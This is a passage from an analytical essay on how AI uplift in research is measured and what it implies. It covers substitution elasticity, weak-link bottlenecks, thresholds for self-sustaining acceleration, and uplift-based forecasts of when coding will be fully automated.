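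The formula also assumes that people divide their time well, that doubling all the work doubles its value, and that one σ applies to every pair of tasks. Even if these assumptions hold, small errors in the data can change the prediction greatly. Suppose the uplift in value is 2 and the uplift on old tasks is 1.5. Then σ is 0.42, and the predicted uplift at f = 90 percent is 51. If the uplift on old tasks were 1.3, the prediction would be about 440, and if it were 1.7, the prediction would be only 20. The confidence intervals in METR's second trial were wider than the range from 1.3 to 1.7.

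No study described so far measured both uplifts for the same people. METR's survey asked about value and speed, but its speed question is closest to measuring uplift on new tasks. Using the median speed answer of 3 as U_old, with a U_value of 2, gives an impossible σ of about −0.6.

Epoch AI's data have the same limitation. It used language models to estimate how long each code change by 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 percent of contributor-days contained work estimated at more than 24 hours, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. To estimate σ, researchers would have to time people on tasks listed before those people had agents, and separately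 assess the value of what they produce now.

Even a perfect estimate of σ would cover only the tasks that AI had already taken over when the measurements were made. Extra code may make up for some missing analysis today, but nothing makes up for a badly chosen research question. In that case, σ would fall as automation reached tasks like choosing questions, and an estimate based on earlier tasks would be too optimistic.

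### When AI does all the research

As f approaches 1, the uplift in value given by the formula goes to infinity, because the formula assumes unlimited AI labor. With a limited number of AI workers, output levels off. The table gives the output, again at σ = 0.5, of a laboratory whose 100 researchers would produce 100 units without AI. These figures assume that an AI worker is as good as a researcher at any task it can do.

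| Automated share | 10,000 AI workers | 20,000 AI workers | Unlimited AI labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 396 | 398 | 400 |
| 90% | 5,525 | 7,117 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 10,100 | 19,998 | 1,000,000 |
| 100%, with no people | 10,000 | 20,000 | no limit |

Doubling the number of AI workers raises output by half a percent when AI does half of the tasks, by 29 percent when it does 90 percent of them, and by 100 percent when it does all of them. So even an accurate measurement of the value of extra AI workers in a laboratory where AI does half of the tasks would greatly understate their value in one where AI does all of them.

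Output per human hour is undefined once people spend no time on the research, and it stops being useful before then. If the only remaining employee spends an hour a week reading a report on the agents' work, cutting this to half an hour doubles output per human hour without producing any more research.

Output then depends on AI labor, which modelers express as N = K · C^γ, and on experimental compute. The elasticity of substitution between the two determines how much each extra AI worker adds. Both inputs run on chips, so a laboratory with a fixed stock has to divide them between running agents and running the agents' experiments. Research per chip, or per dollar, would be a more informative measure than any uplift.

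### The last human tasks

Laboratories may spend a long time in the upper rows of that table. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) argues that progress depends on the weakest links in the research process. For example, a rocket can't fly without an engine, however good its other parts are. Jones thinks research tasks combine roughly as a harmonic mean, which corresponds to σ = 0.5. If half of the tasks in cancer research became infinitely productive and the other half stayed at 1, output would rise only from 1 to 2. His example assumes that researchers stay on their original tasks. If those working on the automated half moved to the other half, output would rise to 4, still a modest gain given infinite productivity on half of the tasks.

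Statistical software does in seconds what would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but Jones sees no sign that economics has progressed ten times as fast since the software arrived. He also notes that over five decades, the number of calculations a computer performs per dollar rose by a factor of about 10^17, while productivity in the whole economy roughly tripled. He cites a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how inputs combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The inputs were complements in every field, and the median σ was around 0.5. But the study compared teams with different people, not laboratories with different amounts of AI, so it is only indirect evidence about agents.

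Errors make weak links worse because even small error rates compound over many steps. If a project has fifty steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 98 percent of the time, the whole project succeeds only 36 percent of the time. Jones doubts that language models are reliable enough yet to work without people checking them.

His model also shows how much the share of tasks automated matters compared with AI's ability. At σ = 0.5, AI can't speed up progress tenfold until it automates about half of the research tasks people do now, no matter how capable it is. If it automates 60 percent of those tasks, machines have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now to reach that speedup. If it automates 80 percent, they have to become only about 10 times as productive.

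The first of two replies to the weak-link argument is that AI may reach the remaining tasks as well. Statistical software never went on to choose economists' research questions, so its history is weak evidence about a technology that might. In the growth model of Davidson and colleagues, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough. There are also early signs that AI is reaching tasks that once looked safe from automation. AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, the ability to judge which research is worth doing. But those tests used tasks with verifiable answers, which are probably the easiest for AI.

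Jones's equations are compatible with this reply. He expects very capable AI could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because nearly all the tasks in those fields are cognitive, but drug development or particle physics would gain much less. The disagreement is mainly about how soon AI will be able to do the last tasks, which σ doesn't measure. A low σ implies that most of the gain comes when those last tasks are automated. With unlimited AI labor and σ = 0.5, going from 90 to 99 percent automation increases output a hundredfold, so years of modest gains wouldn't be good evidence against a sudden jump later.

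The second reply is that a laboratory can reorganize its work to eliminate some of the human tasks. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog contrasts a programmer who plans a component and gives the AI a repository to work in with a manager who asks the AI to make the system do something. With the manager, the AI plans in its own way, so it doesn't have to become better than the programmer at the programmer's kind of planning. The reader thinks managers might start working like this well before programmers reach the very high uplifts that forecasters associate with full automation. But the best programmers could also far exceed those uplifts before any manager is ready to do without them.

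Some weak links would remain even without people. Cunningham and colleagues consider the case in which AI can improve only one of two algorithms that training requires. If each accounts for half of the computation, making one ten times as efficient reduces the total by a factor of 1.8, and even unlimited improvement to it would reduce the original total by at most a factor of 2. They expect this kind of uneven improvement to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up and then slows again.

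### Calibrating the feedback loop

The threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculate for self-sustaining acceleration, 15 percent more research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, comes from three quantities whose product has to exceed 1:

return to research × research effort per unit of capability × capability per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, so the ratio is 1. They estimate the third quantity at 6.5, so making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score on the index by 6.5 points. The second quantity, the gain in research productivity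 per point, must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by 15 percent.

For comparison, they take the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when there was no conclusive evidence of any uplift, and Opus 4.8. Since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, each point raised reported productivity by about 9 percent.

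The 9 percent is below the threshold, but the condition concerns the gain in total research effort, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to be smaller because labor accounts for only a fraction of research. If labor accounted for a third and AI only made people faster, the gain would be about 3 percent. But people's reports of their own productivity may leave out research that agents do unassisted. This omission may be small while people remain essential, but once research is done without people, the omitted work is AI's entire effect.

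An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If uplift had risen from 1 to 1.5 over the first ten points and then to 4 over the last six, the gain per point would have risen from 4 percent to 18 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably increasing.

The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate the paper lists, by Anson Ho (2026), puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year when it includes every stage of training. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and 9 percent exceeds it. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI's hundredfold increase in inference for coding suggests that inputs have been growing faster. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect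 of capability on research the most uncertain relationship in the model, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What inference spending implies

The cost-share formula, γ · S_K, gives research effort per index point without using uplift. S_K is the share of research spending that goes to inference. With γ between 0.15 and 0.3, reaching 9 percent requires an S_K between 30 and 60 percent, and reaching the 15 percent threshold requires one between 50 and 100 percent.

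Those shares look high for a period in which laboratories were also paying for researchers and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Inference spending has grown since then, but if the two routes were measuring the same thing, either S_K would have to be far higher than such figures suggest or γ would have to be far higher.

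Reported uplift and S_K may disagree partly because they measure different gains. Reported uplift compares AI with no AI, so it includes the gain from the first few questions to a chatbot, which may save hours and cost cents. In a laboratory that spends its budget well, S_K reflects what the next 1 percent of AI labor would add. That can be small even when the total gain is large, just as people value tap water highly but wouldn't pay much for an extra liter.

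The cost-share route has an advantage for forecasts of full automation because it doesn't depend on human hours. If a laboratory without any researchers divides its spending equally between inference and experiments, S_K is 50 percent, and each index point adds between 7.5 and 15 percent to research effort. Removing people from research therefore might not be enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues argue more generally that full automation doesn't guarantee a self-sustaining acceleration, because improvements may become harder to find and other inputs may run short. But the numbers in this example depend on a γ estimated from older models, and a laboratory of AI researchers might divide its budget quite differently.

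### Dating automated coding from uplift

AI Futures Project relies more directly on uplift to forecast when AI companies will have an Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group previously forecast the milestone by extrapolating METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks AI can complete. But it was unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough. In August 2026 the group added a method based on coding uplift, which it now gives the most weight.

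The simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are that coding uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. An Automated Coder would then arrive around May 2028, if companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

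| Change to the assumptions | Months until the milestone |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Milestone at an uplift of 32 | 25 |
| Milestone at an uplift of 100 | 33 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 33 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |

The required uplift matters less than the growth rate, because exponential growth covers the distance from 20 to 100 in a year. The uplift reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain (the amount above 1) doubled about every two months. The group lengthens this doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend. It argues that exaggeration wouldn't affect the doubling time much unless the exaggeration itself had been growing. This is correct if people always overstate their gain by the same proportion. But if everyone's estimate of total productivity were 20 percent too high, the true uplift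 would have risen from 1.04 to 3.3, and the gain would have doubled nearly six times instead of 3.6. The surveys also covered different sets of staff, since the first figure came from some of the heaviest users of Claude Code.

The full model contains a module that combines human coders and AI agents into total coding labor. Present uplift determines one of the module's parameters, and the growth rate of uplift determines another. The forecasters choose a third, which describes how the difficulty of coding tasks is distributed. The model then calculates when AI could do the full range of tasks. In the median case, uplift is 32 at that point.

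In the comments on a post by the AI Futures Project, a reader objected that no speedup of human coders, however large, shows that AI can work without them. The reader argued that if AI multiplies what coders do, then without coders there is nothing to multiply, and asked whether evidence of AI working independently should count for much more. The reply was that AI is gradually taking over more of the coding until it can do all of it, so the speedup is a valid proxy for how close AI is to that point.

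The equal-task example supports the objection. An uplift of 20 means that AI has taken over 95 percent of the tasks if σ is 0, but only 78 percent if σ is 0.5. In both cases, a company that fired its engineers would produce nothing, because some necessary tasks would go undone. No finite uplift corresponds to an Automated Coder unless AI can also do the remaining tasks, at least badly. The project's model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do them. It represents the automated share as an S-shaped curve that would eventually rise above 100 percent, because the forecasters consider it unrealistic that people will always be better at some important coding tasks. They may well be right, but since the model assumes that AI will reach the last task, uplift data can only help to estimate when.

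Gradual progress so far doesn't rule out a slowdown near full automation. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, suggests that AI's judgment and trustworthiness may improve more slowly than its technical skill. If these qualities and technical skill are strong complements, uplift could grow more slowly once trustworthiness becomes the bottleneck.

The group finds it encouraging that extrapolating uplift, time horizons and AI company revenue gives similar dates. This agreement deserves some weight, but the same people chose the parameters for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing.

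### Data that laboratories could publish

Both forecasts use reported uplift because laboratories publish little else. Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would prefer, choosing items that companies could measure and share.

| Data | What they would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Spending on inference for research, by area and over time | S_K, for which there are no public data |
| Spending on experimental compute, by area and over time | How far a shortage of experiments would hold back AI researchers |
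| Research staff by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers | The human share of research effort and its growth |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | Growth in research effort |
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | Growth in algorithmic efficiency |
| The share of technical advances that AI produced | AI's direct contribution to research |
| Results of agents working alone on real training problems | What AI adds without people |
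| Interviews with staff about AI's weaknesses in research | Which tasks people still have to do |

The randomized trial of extra capability that they also propose would at least put uplift into the units their condition requires.

The spending figures would probably be the easiest to produce, since companies already have to account for their chips and salaries. The share of advances comes closest to measuring substitution, but a laboratory would need a consistent rule for crediting them. If a person suggests a direction, an agent tries 500 variants and another person notices that one works, the advance could be credited to the AI, to the people, or to both.

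A monthly series of any of these data would be much more useful than a single figure. A single value of S_K gives one estimate of γ · S_K for the laboratory as it is now. A series that also included staff numbers and the automated share could show whether extra AI labor was becoming more valuable as people did less of the research.
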